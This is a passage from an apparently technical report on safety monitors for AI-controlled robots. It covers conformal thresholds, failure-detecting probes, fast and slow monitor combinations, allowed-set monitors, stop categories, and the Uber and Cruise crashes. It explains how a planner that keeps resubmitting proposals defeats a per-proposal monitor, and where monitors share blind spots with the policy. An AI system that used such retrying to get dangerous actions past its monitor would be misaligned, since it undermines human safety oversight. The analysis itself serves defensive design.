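A score is useful only with a threshold, and the usual way to set one is conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer has 99 successful runs that the detector did not train on and wants false alarms on at most 5% of successful runs. The procedure is short:

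1. Record the highest score that each run reached.
2. Sort the 99 values from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new run exceeds it.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any detector, however its scores are distributed.

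It does require enough runs. With fewer than 19 successes, no recorded value is high enough to support a 5% limit.

SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a version whose threshold changes during the run, because some moments, such as closing the gripper, may produce high scores even when nothing is wrong. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold to estimate when a failure begins. On the square-nut task, where a successful run took 151 steps on average, STAC took 352 steps to raise an alarm with its usual fixed threshold and 119 with a changing one. The switch also raised a weighted measure of its accuracy from 38% to 76%. On a modified version of another task, however, it lowered accuracy from 72% to 46%.

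The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. The true rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of those sets, and exceeds 10% for about one in 40.

More seriously, the rule doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any failures, because the calibration used only successful runs. A detector that produced random numbers would also satisfy the rule, and would catch only about 5% of failed runs.

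The guarantee also may not hold when conditions change. A different floor, a dimmer room or a reworded instruction can shift all the scores, so a new run is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank. When Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions on the real robot but kept the threshold from ordinary runs, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Gu and colleagues found that false alarms on unseen tasks exceeded the allowed limit in three of five benchmarks.

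### Newer attempts to cope with unseen tasks

To prepare the SAFE detector for new conditions, *SAFECAST* adds runs with clutter, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real arm, this raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 with one VLA and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. But more than half of the runs in these tests failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.73 with the first VLA, better than SAFE with or without the added runs, and 0.77 with the second.

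*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the late alarms and the missing guarantee on failures. Its detector, VLA-TuG, is a probe trained only on the part of a failed run before the mistake, so it learns what leads up to a failure rather than what the aftermath looks like. A Gemini model labeled the start of each failure from the videos.

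Each detector's score is the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random as soon as they started would score 20%.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unseen kind of skill | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real arm, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Real arm, unseen task | 25.8% | 25.1% |

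In the last row, where a real robot faced a new task, both detectors were only slightly better than random at raising an alarm before the failure. These figures are noisy because the real-robot test had only 399 runs across eight tabletop tasks, but they are consistent with SAFE's own results, which also dropped on unseen real tasks.

The new calibration method also uses failed runs. It accepts a threshold only if the data show, with 90% confidence, that false alarms will stay within a set limit and that the detector will catch at least a set share of failures in time. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test set-ups, depending on the target, no threshold qualified and the method returned none. Podolinsky and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage, because the engineer learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

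When the method returned a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases. An ordinary conformal threshold met its limit in 57 to 71% of cases on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unseen ones. The limits were loose, though, allowing false alarms on 10 to 50% of successful runs.

The method also guarantees that a minimum share of alarms will be followed by a failure. That minimum was between 58 and 71%. Since 58% of all runs in this benchmark failed, the lowest guarantee is no better than what random alarms would achieve.

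### Failing a task and causing harm

All of these detectors flag task failure, which is different from danger. An arm that drops an empty plastic cup has failed its task but hurt nobody. One of the real tasks for SAFE was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the blade passed a few centimetres from someone's hand on the way, the run would still count as a success.

Conformal prediction can make this worse. An engineer who calibrates the threshold on completed runs treats everything in them as normal, including near misses. If the robot often passes close to people while completing its task, calibration will set a threshold that allows this behaviour.

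VLA-TuG sorts failures into ten types, such as grasping the wrong object or making no progress, but none of them is harm to a person. The closest is knocking over or dropping an object. On the real arm, 57% of the failures were failed grasps, and in 12% the robot got stuck. Stopping the robot in these cases may save time, but it will rarely prevent an injury.

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three kinds. Action safety concerns physical limits such as collisions and force, decision safety concerns whether an action is appropriate in context, and human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. Task completion is distinct from all three, but signs of failure can still warn of danger. For example, an arm that is losing its grip on a pot of soup is both about to fail and dangerous.

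An alarm that correctly predicts a dropped plastic cup counts as correct in the detector's error rates, but if it triggers a veto, it causes a false stop because there was no danger. A detector could therefore have an excellent ROC-AUC and still be a poor safety monitor.

Training a detector to recognize danger directly would require examples of dangerous runs. Just showing with 90% confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of such runs would take 45 of them, with none missed. They would have to come from simulation or staged tests with dummies, since nobody can let a robot injure people to collect them. A filter that measures distance or contact force avoids much of this problem because it checks for a physical hazard and doesn't have to predict whether the task will succeed.

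### Fast and slow monitors together

A probe can produce a score at every step, but the score alone doesn't show what is wrong or whether it matters. A large vision-language model can assess both, but it may take seconds. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues combined a fast classifier that flags unusual situations with a slower language model that then determines whether the robot needs to respond.

The result depends on the rule for combining the monitors' alarms. Suppose a fast probe catches 70% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of good runs, while a slow model catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of good runs. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows.

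| When the robot stops | Failures caught | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both object | 63% | 2% |
| If either objects | 97% | 28% |

Requiring both monitors to agree before stopping the robot makes sense when the likely harm is a dropped cup. When the harm could be dangerous, either monitor should be able to stop the robot, because requiring both means the slow model never examines a hazard that the fast one misses. The engineer then has to reduce false stops in some other way. The independence assumption also makes both rows look better than they should, since many VLAs were developed from vision-language models and may share their blind spots.

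A slow model's verdict is also out of date by the time it arrives. If the model takes two seconds to analyse an image of an empty kitchen, someone walking at 1.5 m/s could come 3 metres closer before it reports that nobody is near the soup. To keep a distance of 1 metre using that verdict alone, the robot would need an image that showed nobody within 4 metres of the pot, and most kitchens aren't that large.

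A slow model is therefore better suited to facts that change slowly, such as whether a pot is hot or an aisle is closed. A fast sensor can track where people are. As in the example of the hot pan and the child, the slow model can set the distance that a fast filter enforces, but the model's output should expire if no newer output replaces it.

### Is a probe inside the policy independent?

A probe is arguably independent of the policy because it has its own weights and training labels. A policy can choose a bad action while its internal signals still show that something is wrong, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that these signals retain information about progress even in failed runs. A probe can also use information that no outside observer has, with almost no delay. In the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the best detector on unseen tasks read internal signals.

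The argument against using a probe is that all of its input comes from the policy. If the VLA's vision system misses a glass door, the numbers that reach the probe may contain no trace of the door, so a common-cause failure is likely. VLA-TuG has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the policy it watches, so the policy does nearly all of the processing behind VLA-TuG's output. This is far less separation than Kim and colleagues ask for.

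If the policy's computer hangs, the probe stops receiving signals, so the robot has to treat a missing score as an alarm. Retraining the policy can change what its internal numbers mean, so the probe may need retraining too. VLA-TuG takes only seven seconds to train, but engineers would first need new labelled runs of the updated policy, including failures, and would then have to set the threshold again.

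The case against treating a probe as an independent monitor is stronger where people could get hurt. A probe is worth having because it takes little compute and can catch some mistakes before an outside monitor could. But it can't replace a monitor with its own sensors. An engineer who calculates how often the policy and its monitors miss the same hazard should count the probe as part of the policy unless tests on the specific robot show otherwise.

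## Missed hazards, false stops and repeated proposals

A monitor can miss a hazard by letting a dangerous proposal or state pass, or make a false stop by vetoing when there is no danger. Both errors can look rare per decision but happen often over full shifts, as the robot's planner keeps making new proposals.

### Error rates over a shift

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor makes ten decisions a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If one decision in 10,000 is a false stop and the errors are independent, the robot stops unnecessarily about 29 times a shift. If someone needs two minutes to check the aisle and restart it each time, the robot loses almost an hour per shift.

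| False stops per decision | Per robot and shift | Per shift with 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 | 1,440 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.9 | 144 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.29 | 14 |

Real errors tend to come in runs. A reflection on a wet floor might last two seconds and cause 20 wrong decisions in a row, but it stops the robot only once. If errors typically lasted that long, 29 wrong decisions would mean one or two stops. An error rate per decision is hard to interpret without knowing how long a typical error lasts, and an engineer learns more by counting stops per shift.

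Missed hazards should be counted as a share of hazards, not of all decisions, because most decisions involve no hazard. A hazard counts as missed if the monitor doesn't detect it in time to brake. If a pallet comes into view at 3 metres and the robot has to start braking at 1 metre, the monitor checks for it about ten times in between. If each check had a 10% chance of missing the pallet, independently of the others, all ten would miss it once in 10 billion approaches. But the misses are usually not independent, because whatever hides an obstacle from the first check usually hides it from the tenth as well. For example, a scanner that can't detect a glass door will miss it however often it scans.

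The monitor can reduce false stops by stopping the robot only after two alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, this cuts the 29 false stops per shift to about one in 350 shifts. The second check takes another tenth of a second, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm. But the monitor would have to wait more than two seconds to filter out the two-second reflection, and the robot would travel over 4 metres in that time.

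Raising the alarm threshold also reduces false stops, but it makes the monitor miss more hazards. If a monitor makes each kind of error once in 10,000 and its sensor noise follows a normal distribution, cutting false stops to 1 in 100,000 raises missed hazards to about 1 in 1,300. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a paper about monitors for software agents, applies a classical result from statistics to this trade-off. For a given set of measurements, there is a lowest possible false-stop rate at each rate of missed hazards, and no rule or combination of models can go below it without better information.

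### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's developmental self-driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo SUV. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the car's data.

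| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | The software classified her as an unknown object that would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
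| 1.5 | 44 mph | An unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | A bicycle fully in the car's path; the software recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the wheel |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving across the road. It also didn't account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. For more than four seconds, the software missed the hazard because its prediction was wrong.

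Uber told investigators that it had added the delay at 1.2 seconds because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The car gave the operator no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

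A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much the design reduced the car's ability to stop. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required a steady deceleration of 8.4 m/s², and police estimated that the car could manage about 9 on that road. Full braking might therefore have stopped it just in time if the brakes had engaged instantly, but real brakes take time to engage. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped much less, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

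The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which used a separate radar and camera and could detect pedestrians. This system was an independent monitor in most important respects, but it was off because the car deactivated it whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said the car did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

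Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research independently tested the same model of car with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

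The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system's brake commands would take priority, and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

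Uber had good reason to worry about false stops, since a car that brakes violently for no reason can cause a crash. The designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up system also put avoiding needless interventions ahead of preventing every crash. Uber's mistake was to reduce false stops by adding a delay when there was no time to spare, and to rely on a distracted person to respond during the delay.

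### Why retrying defeats a monitor

When a monitor rejects a proposal, most planners make another one. The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor's decisions don't affect later proposals. Ray points out that error rates measured without a veto may not hold once blocking changes those proposals.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every action the planner could propose is dangerous. The monitor tests each proposal using a separate noisy measurement and wrongly accepts 5% of them. The planner submits one proposal after another and carries out the first that passes. The chance that a dangerous action passes within k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which rises with each try.

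| Tries | Chance that a dangerous proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The planner doesn't have to be malicious or even know that the monitor exists. It only has to keep trying different things.

These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent. If one cause made it wrong about all the proposals or none of them, the chance of at least one error would stay at 5% however many tries there were. If it never made more than one error in a series of tries, the chance would reach 50% after ten tries and 100% after 20. An engineer who has measured only the 5% error rate can't tell which of these cases applies.

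Retrying is most harmful when most of the planner's proposals are bad. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals and correctly accepts 95% of good ones, and the planner keeps going until something passes. If half its proposals are bad, the robot carries out a bad one 5% of the time. If 99 out of 100 are bad, for example because the planner has misread the scene, that rises to 84%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found a related limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which studied models that write code and retry until their programs pass a set of tests. Extra attempts can't reduce the chance that a program which passes is wrong, and the best number of attempts was often below ten.

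Many robot policies now routinely generate several proposals for each decision. In *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language-action model draws between 4 and 32 candidate actions, a small network scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. With 16 candidates on a real arm, this raised task success from 58.3% to 71.9%. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), choosing between just two candidates raised success on three real tasks from 44.7% to 67.3%.

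Choosing among candidates helps a robot do its job. But the scores in both systems predict task success, not danger, and the robot always carries out the highest-scoring candidate, even if all of them are bad. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) argues that this method helps on average as long as the scoring model is right more than half the time and its errors are independent of the policy's. A model that was right 60% of the time would meet the accuracy condition, but as a safety monitor it would let through 40% of the dangerous proposals.

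More candidates don't always help either. One of the simpler selection rules Park and colleagues tested for comparison picks the most typical candidate. With one of the two VLAs, the rule's success rate fell from 84.5% with 8 candidates to 82.3% with 32, slightly below the 83.5% the policy achieved without selection.

Fast checks make the problem worse because they give a planner time for many attempts. Park and colleagues' scoring network takes about a millisecond. When Hsieh and colleagues used GPT-6 to choose between two candidates, each decision took 7.4 seconds. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 such checkers, finds that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it is given, the less a good score tends to mean. The checks that are easiest to repeat 50 times are therefore often the least reliable when repeated.

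One remedy is to limit the number of tries and count every one. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an error budget that covers every check, including those that end in rejection. In its example, a check with a one-in-four chance of accepting a bad proposal has a 58% chance of accepting it at least once in three independent tries. Keeping the total chance below 5% over ten tries requires each check to wrongly accept no more than 0.5% of bad proposals.

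Tightening the check works even if the errors are not independent, but the check then rejects more good proposals and needs more testing. If a check with normally distributed noise accepts 5% of bad proposals and rejects 5% of good ones, tightening it to accept only 0.5% of bad proposals makes it reject about 24% of good ones. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that the number of bad cases the check must reject in testing, without accepting any, rises from about 59 to about 600.

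### Deciding what is allowed before reading the proposal

Wan and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the monitor works out a set of allowed actions before it looks at the planner's proposed action. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1 m/s and its scanner shows a pallet 1 metre ahead, give or take 20 cm. The brakes can slow the robot at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², depending on the floor.

1. The monitor lists every state it can't rule out. Here the pallet is between 0.8 and 1.2 metres away and the deceleration is between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s².
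2. For each of these states, it determines which speed commands would still leave the robot room to stop. With the pallet at 1.2 metres and good brakes, anything up to 2.3 m/s would do.
3. It keeps only the commands that are safe in all of these states. The worst case is a pallet at 0.8 metres and a slippery floor, which leaves speeds up to about 1.4 m/s.
4. It fixes this set before reading the proposal.
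5. If the proposal is in the set, the robot carries it out. If not, the fallback takes over.

A planner can now propose 2 m/s 50 times, or try 1.9 and 1.8 instead, and get the same answer each time. The monitor fails only if the set of allowed speeds contains a dangerous one, for example because the pallet is actually 0.5 metres away. That is a single error in measuring the scene, and repeated proposals don't make it more likely.

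The paper's main theorem is that if the allowed set contains a dangerous action with probability p, the worst possible planner gets a dangerous proposal through with probability p. No planner can exceed this, even with access to the true state of the world, the sensor noise and the allowed set. A monitor can therefore guarantee a limit for every planner only if it controls the errors across the whole set, not just for each proposal separately.

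Over a whole run, the chance that the robot breaks a safety rule is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimate during the run. Each ε is the chance, at one decision, that the monitor computes the set wrongly from its estimate, and Σ adds these up. η is the chance that the safety case made in advance is wrong, for example because the fallback doesn't work as designed.

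Suppose that Γ is 0.001 per shift and η is 0.0005. If the monitor computes the set of allowed actions with a fixed, correct procedure, every ε is zero and the bound is 0.0015, or one violation in about 670 shifts. If it instead uses a statistical test that errs once in a million decisions, 288,000 decisions add 0.288 to the bound, which makes it nearly useless. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistical methods only to estimate the state, and not to derive the allowed actions from that estimate.

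The monitor's estimates of every quantity it tracks have to be right at the same time, throughout the shift. If it tracks 13 quantities, gives each a 95% range, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges contain the true values is 51%.

Older designs set limits that don't depend on the proposed command, provided their measurements are accurate. A barrier filter, for example, limits acceleration based on the robot's distance and speed. RoboGuard comes close to this because it generates its rules from the map without using the user's instruction. But it uses a language model to generate the rules again at each check, so a retried command could be checked against different rules with a different gap. Generating the rules once for each scene and keeping them would remove that risk.

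### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires the no-bypass rule, and nothing the planner reports may enlarge the allowed set. The monitor may use the planner's suggestions to shrink it. But if the monitor skipped a check whenever the planner reported high confidence, a planner that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

The most demanding assumption is that Γ and η hold for every planner. A conformal prediction threshold calibrated on one policy's runs doesn't satisfy this, because another policy might take the robot into situations that didn't occur in those runs. The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of a planner that picks heavy loads or routes past blind corners. It assumes that the engineer has already allowed for the worst planner when working out Γ and η, which may be the hardest part of the job.

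Wan and colleagues don't claim that a robot needs this kind of monitor to be safe, since an action outside the allowed set may be harmless. Their bound also covers only safety, and a robot with a poor planner and a good monitor will spend most of its time in the fallback. The paper covers a single monitor on the path to the motors and reports no experiments. It also doesn't explain how to compute which actions are safe in a given state. That computation takes one line of algebra for speeds near a pallet, but nobody has a comparably reliable method for determining which objects a robot may hand to a child.

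### Scenes that look alike

A monitor that works out the allowed set perfectly can still be stuck if its sensors can't tell a safe scene from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues show that any monitor in this position has to satisfy

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The formula compares two scenes, with an action that is safe in one of them and dangerous in the other.

- **ᾱ** limits the chance that the monitor allows something dangerous when the scene is the dangerous one.
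- **β** is the largest acceptable chance that the monitor refuses the action when the scene is the safe one.
- **δ** measures how well the monitor's readings distinguish the scenes. It is 0 if they produce the same readings equally often and 1 if they never produce the same reading.

Suppose the care-home robot may carry a cold pot of soup up to a resident but not a hot one. The pots look the same on camera, except that a hot one may occasionally show a little steam, so let δ = 0.1. The robot has to be useful, so the monitor must allow cold pots at least 95% of the time, which makes β = 0.05. Then ᾱ must be at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the monitor can't be guaranteed to let hot pots through less than 85% of the time.

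The monitor allows the cold pot in at least 95% of cases. Its decision depends only on its readings, and changing the scene from cold to hot can change the probability of any outcome by at most δ, which is 10 percentage points here. So it must also allow the hot pot in at least 85% of cases. A larger model or better rules won't help, because neither changes the readings.

A better sensor does help. Suppose the robot has an infrared thermometer, the cold pot is at 40°C and the hot one is at 60°C. The table keeps β at 0.05 and assumes normally distributed noise. The last column gives the lowest rate a monitor could achieve with that noise, which is sometimes well above the general limit.

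| Typical error of the thermometer | δ | Limit from the formula | Hot pots allowed, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C (hardly better than the camera) | 0.10 | 85% | 92% |
| 20°C | 0.38 | 57% | 74% |
| 10°C | 0.68 | 27% | 36% |
| 6°C | 0.90 | 5% | 5% |
| 5°C | 0.95 | 0% | 1% |

Reducing the thermometer's typical error from 10°C to 5°C cuts dangerous approvals from 36% to 1%. A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), derives that keeping both error rates at 5% requires the readings from the two scenes to differ by at least 3.29 times the typical error. In this case, that means a thermometer accurate to about 6°C.

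Taking several readings can make up for a mediocre sensor. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error, so a thermometer that is typically off by 10°C becomes as accurate as one that is off by 5°C. A robot about to pick up a pot usually has time for this, but a car in the last second before a crash does not. Averaging is useless if safe and dangerous scenes produce identical readings. For example, if hot and cold pots looked exactly alike, a camera could not distinguish them however many photographs it took.

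Telling two scenes apart may not be enough to approve an action. Suppose the warehouse robot can weigh its load precisely but can't measure how slippery the floor is. It can tell a light load on a dry floor from a heavy load on a wet one, because the weights differ. But it still can't determine how fast it may drive, since the floor might also be wet under a light load. The companion paper proves that a set of sensors can be ideal for distinguishing two scenes and still never justify a given action, however many readings the robot takes. Engineers should therefore choose sensors that measure what the safety of each action depends on.

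When no better sensor is available, Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe. The operator can rule out the dangerous scene in advance, for example by having the kitchen release only pots that have cooled. The robot can restrict itself to actions that are safe in both scenes, such as keeping every pot at least a metre from people. If no such action exists, it must switch to its fallback. An operator could also accept a known amount of risk, but by the formula, that risk is at least 85% for the robot with only a camera.

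## What a robot should do after a veto

The safety of a veto depends on what the robot does next. Braking to a standstill is usually enough for the warehouse robot, but other machines, and sometimes the warehouse robot itself, need a different response.

### Safe states

A safe state is one in which the robot can remain without causing harm. This is a narrower condition than being in the safe set. A robot driving at 2 m/s with 3 metres of clear floor ahead is in the safe set because it can still stop in time, but it isn't in a safe state because it would run out of clear floor if it kept driving. The fallback has to bring the robot from a situation like this to a safe state.

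How long a robot can remain in a state depends on what it needs to stay there. A parked cart with spring-loaded brakes needs nothing, so it stays put even with a dead battery and a crashed computer. A two-legged robot standing still needs battery charge, working joint sensors and software that constantly corrects its balance. An aeroplane in level flight needs fuel, so it can reach a lasting safe state only by landing.

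A two-legged robot falls if it loses power, which is a serious hazard. Digit 5, a humanoid that the US company Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass drops from 1 metre to 15 cm above the floor, the fall releases 129 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 1,080 joules. Cutting power to the standing robot could therefore release about four times the 258 joules that a cart of the same weight carries at its full speed of 2 m/s.

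### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a cart | Effect on a biped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Spring-loaded brakes stop it | It collapses |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | It slows under control, then the brakes hold it | It stays up only if it first reaches a pose that needs no power, such as sitting |
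| 2 | On throughout | It stands ready to continue | It stands for as long as its balance control works |

The category numbers don't rank the stops by safety. A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts but gives no control over how the robot comes to rest. A category 2 stop leaves the robot under full control, but the motors can still move it if the software fails. A separate function can monitor the robot for movement during a category 2 stop and cut the power if it detects any. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the 2025 US robot standard uses the term "monitored standstill" instead of "safety-rated monitored stop". Cutting the power is a good response to unexpected movement on a cart, but on a standing biped, a small stagger could trigger the cut and make the robot fall.

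Standards also separate stops by what triggers them. The machine's own safety functions trigger a protective stop, for example when a scanner detects someone in the aisle, and a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A monitor's veto usually leads to a protective stop, which can be of any category. Some designs let the robot continue by itself once the person has left. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off, and it stays in force until someone resets it.

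### How Digit stops

A biped, like a cart, should stop when it loses contact with its safety monitor, but the stop has to leave it sitting or otherwise supported before the power goes off. Agility Robotics' first attempts applied the rules for carts to its biped, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell whenever it had trouble communicating with that controller.

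Agility Robotics next put a safety PLC on its robot Digit. This small industrial computer runs only safety functions and can step in when the main control system makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop that works when communication fails. This stop keeps power on the actuators while the robot slows down and then removes it, according to the company's March 2025 release. Power stays on until Digit can stop without falling, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

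The release rates the safety PLC at performance level d, which corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. That rating doesn't cover the computer that has to keep Digit balanced while it slows down, which neither the release nor the company's history identifies. If the main computer does this and crashes, the safety PLC could still order a stop but might not be able to keep the robot upright. Agility kept all these robots behind physical barriers at customers' sites, partly because of the risk that they would fall.

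### What Agility claims for Digit 5

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) announced a robot that is supposed to work without those barriers. "Cooperatively safe" means that people and the robot can share a space at a safe distance but don't handle the same object at the same time. In 2025, Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer, said that no humanoid had reached this level (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise also explained that the usual fallback for carts, which is to keep away from things and stop when someone comes close, isn't enough for a humanoid because its job is to touch things.

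Digit 5 can respond by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the announcement quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. The detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, which has its own safety processor. techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers the response when someone comes too close.

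A seated robot has little height left to fall from, but sitting down takes time. Suppose Digit needs 2 seconds to sit and someone is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The person covers 3 metres in that time, and a toppling robot could reach about 1.8 metres, so Digit has to start sitting when the person is 4.8 metres away to be seated before they are within reach. If they come round a corner 2.5 metres away, it may be better for Digit to stand still.

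All of this describes what Agility built the robot to do. The company's promotional video shows Digit 5 dropping to its knees as someone turns a corner, but not how often this response works. Neither techAU nor Bloomberg's report, published by Claims Journal as *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), gives a detection rate, a stopping time or a number of falls. Bloomberg reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence about working next to people. Agility expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of that year.

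### ISO 25785-1

The safety standard for robots like Digit will probably come out after Digit 5. The proposal for it, published by the British standards body BSI, explains the gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories.

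ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO, the international standards organisation, listed it as a committee draft under consultation, at stage 30.20. The draft has to pass further votes and can change before publication. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, gave May 2028 as the target in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard when the article was written, and Franklin named falls after a loss of power among the new hazards it has to address. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

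Agility is helping to write the standard, which is normal in standards work but gives the company a say in the rules for its own product. If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will go on general sale about five months before anyone can certify it against the finished standard. This first part will cover only the robot, and ISO plans a second part on how to integrate it safely into a workplace.

### The Cruise crash

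On 2 October 2023, a fallback in a driverless car made a crash in San Francisco much worse. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. Fortune (2024) reported that it stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured but survived.

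The recall documents at NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, state that the car's software mistook the crash for a side impact. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the crash as part of a review that Cruise commissioned, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the decision to keep moving to these errors.

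The review isn't fully independent, because the clients of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that led it, included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). But a company has little reason to invent a defect like this, and Cruise reported the same one to the regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes a collision-detection subsystem that could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The recall covered up to 950 units.

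Pulling over can be a sensible fallback after a minor collision because it clears the lane, but the car first needs to be nearly certain that nobody is underneath it. Let B be the benefit of clearing the lane, H the harm of driving with someone underneath, and p the probability that someone is there. Moving is worthwhile only if pH < B, or p < B/H. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, the car should move only when p is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit something can rarely be that sure, especially if it relies on the same perception system that may have contributed to the crash.

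Cruise's car had already stopped when its software started moving it again. The monitor should therefore treat any fallback that moves a stationary robot as a new proposal and check it like any other. After contact with a person or an unidentified object, the robot should stay still by default until someone has checked the scene.

### A patient, a pan of hot oil and a fire exit

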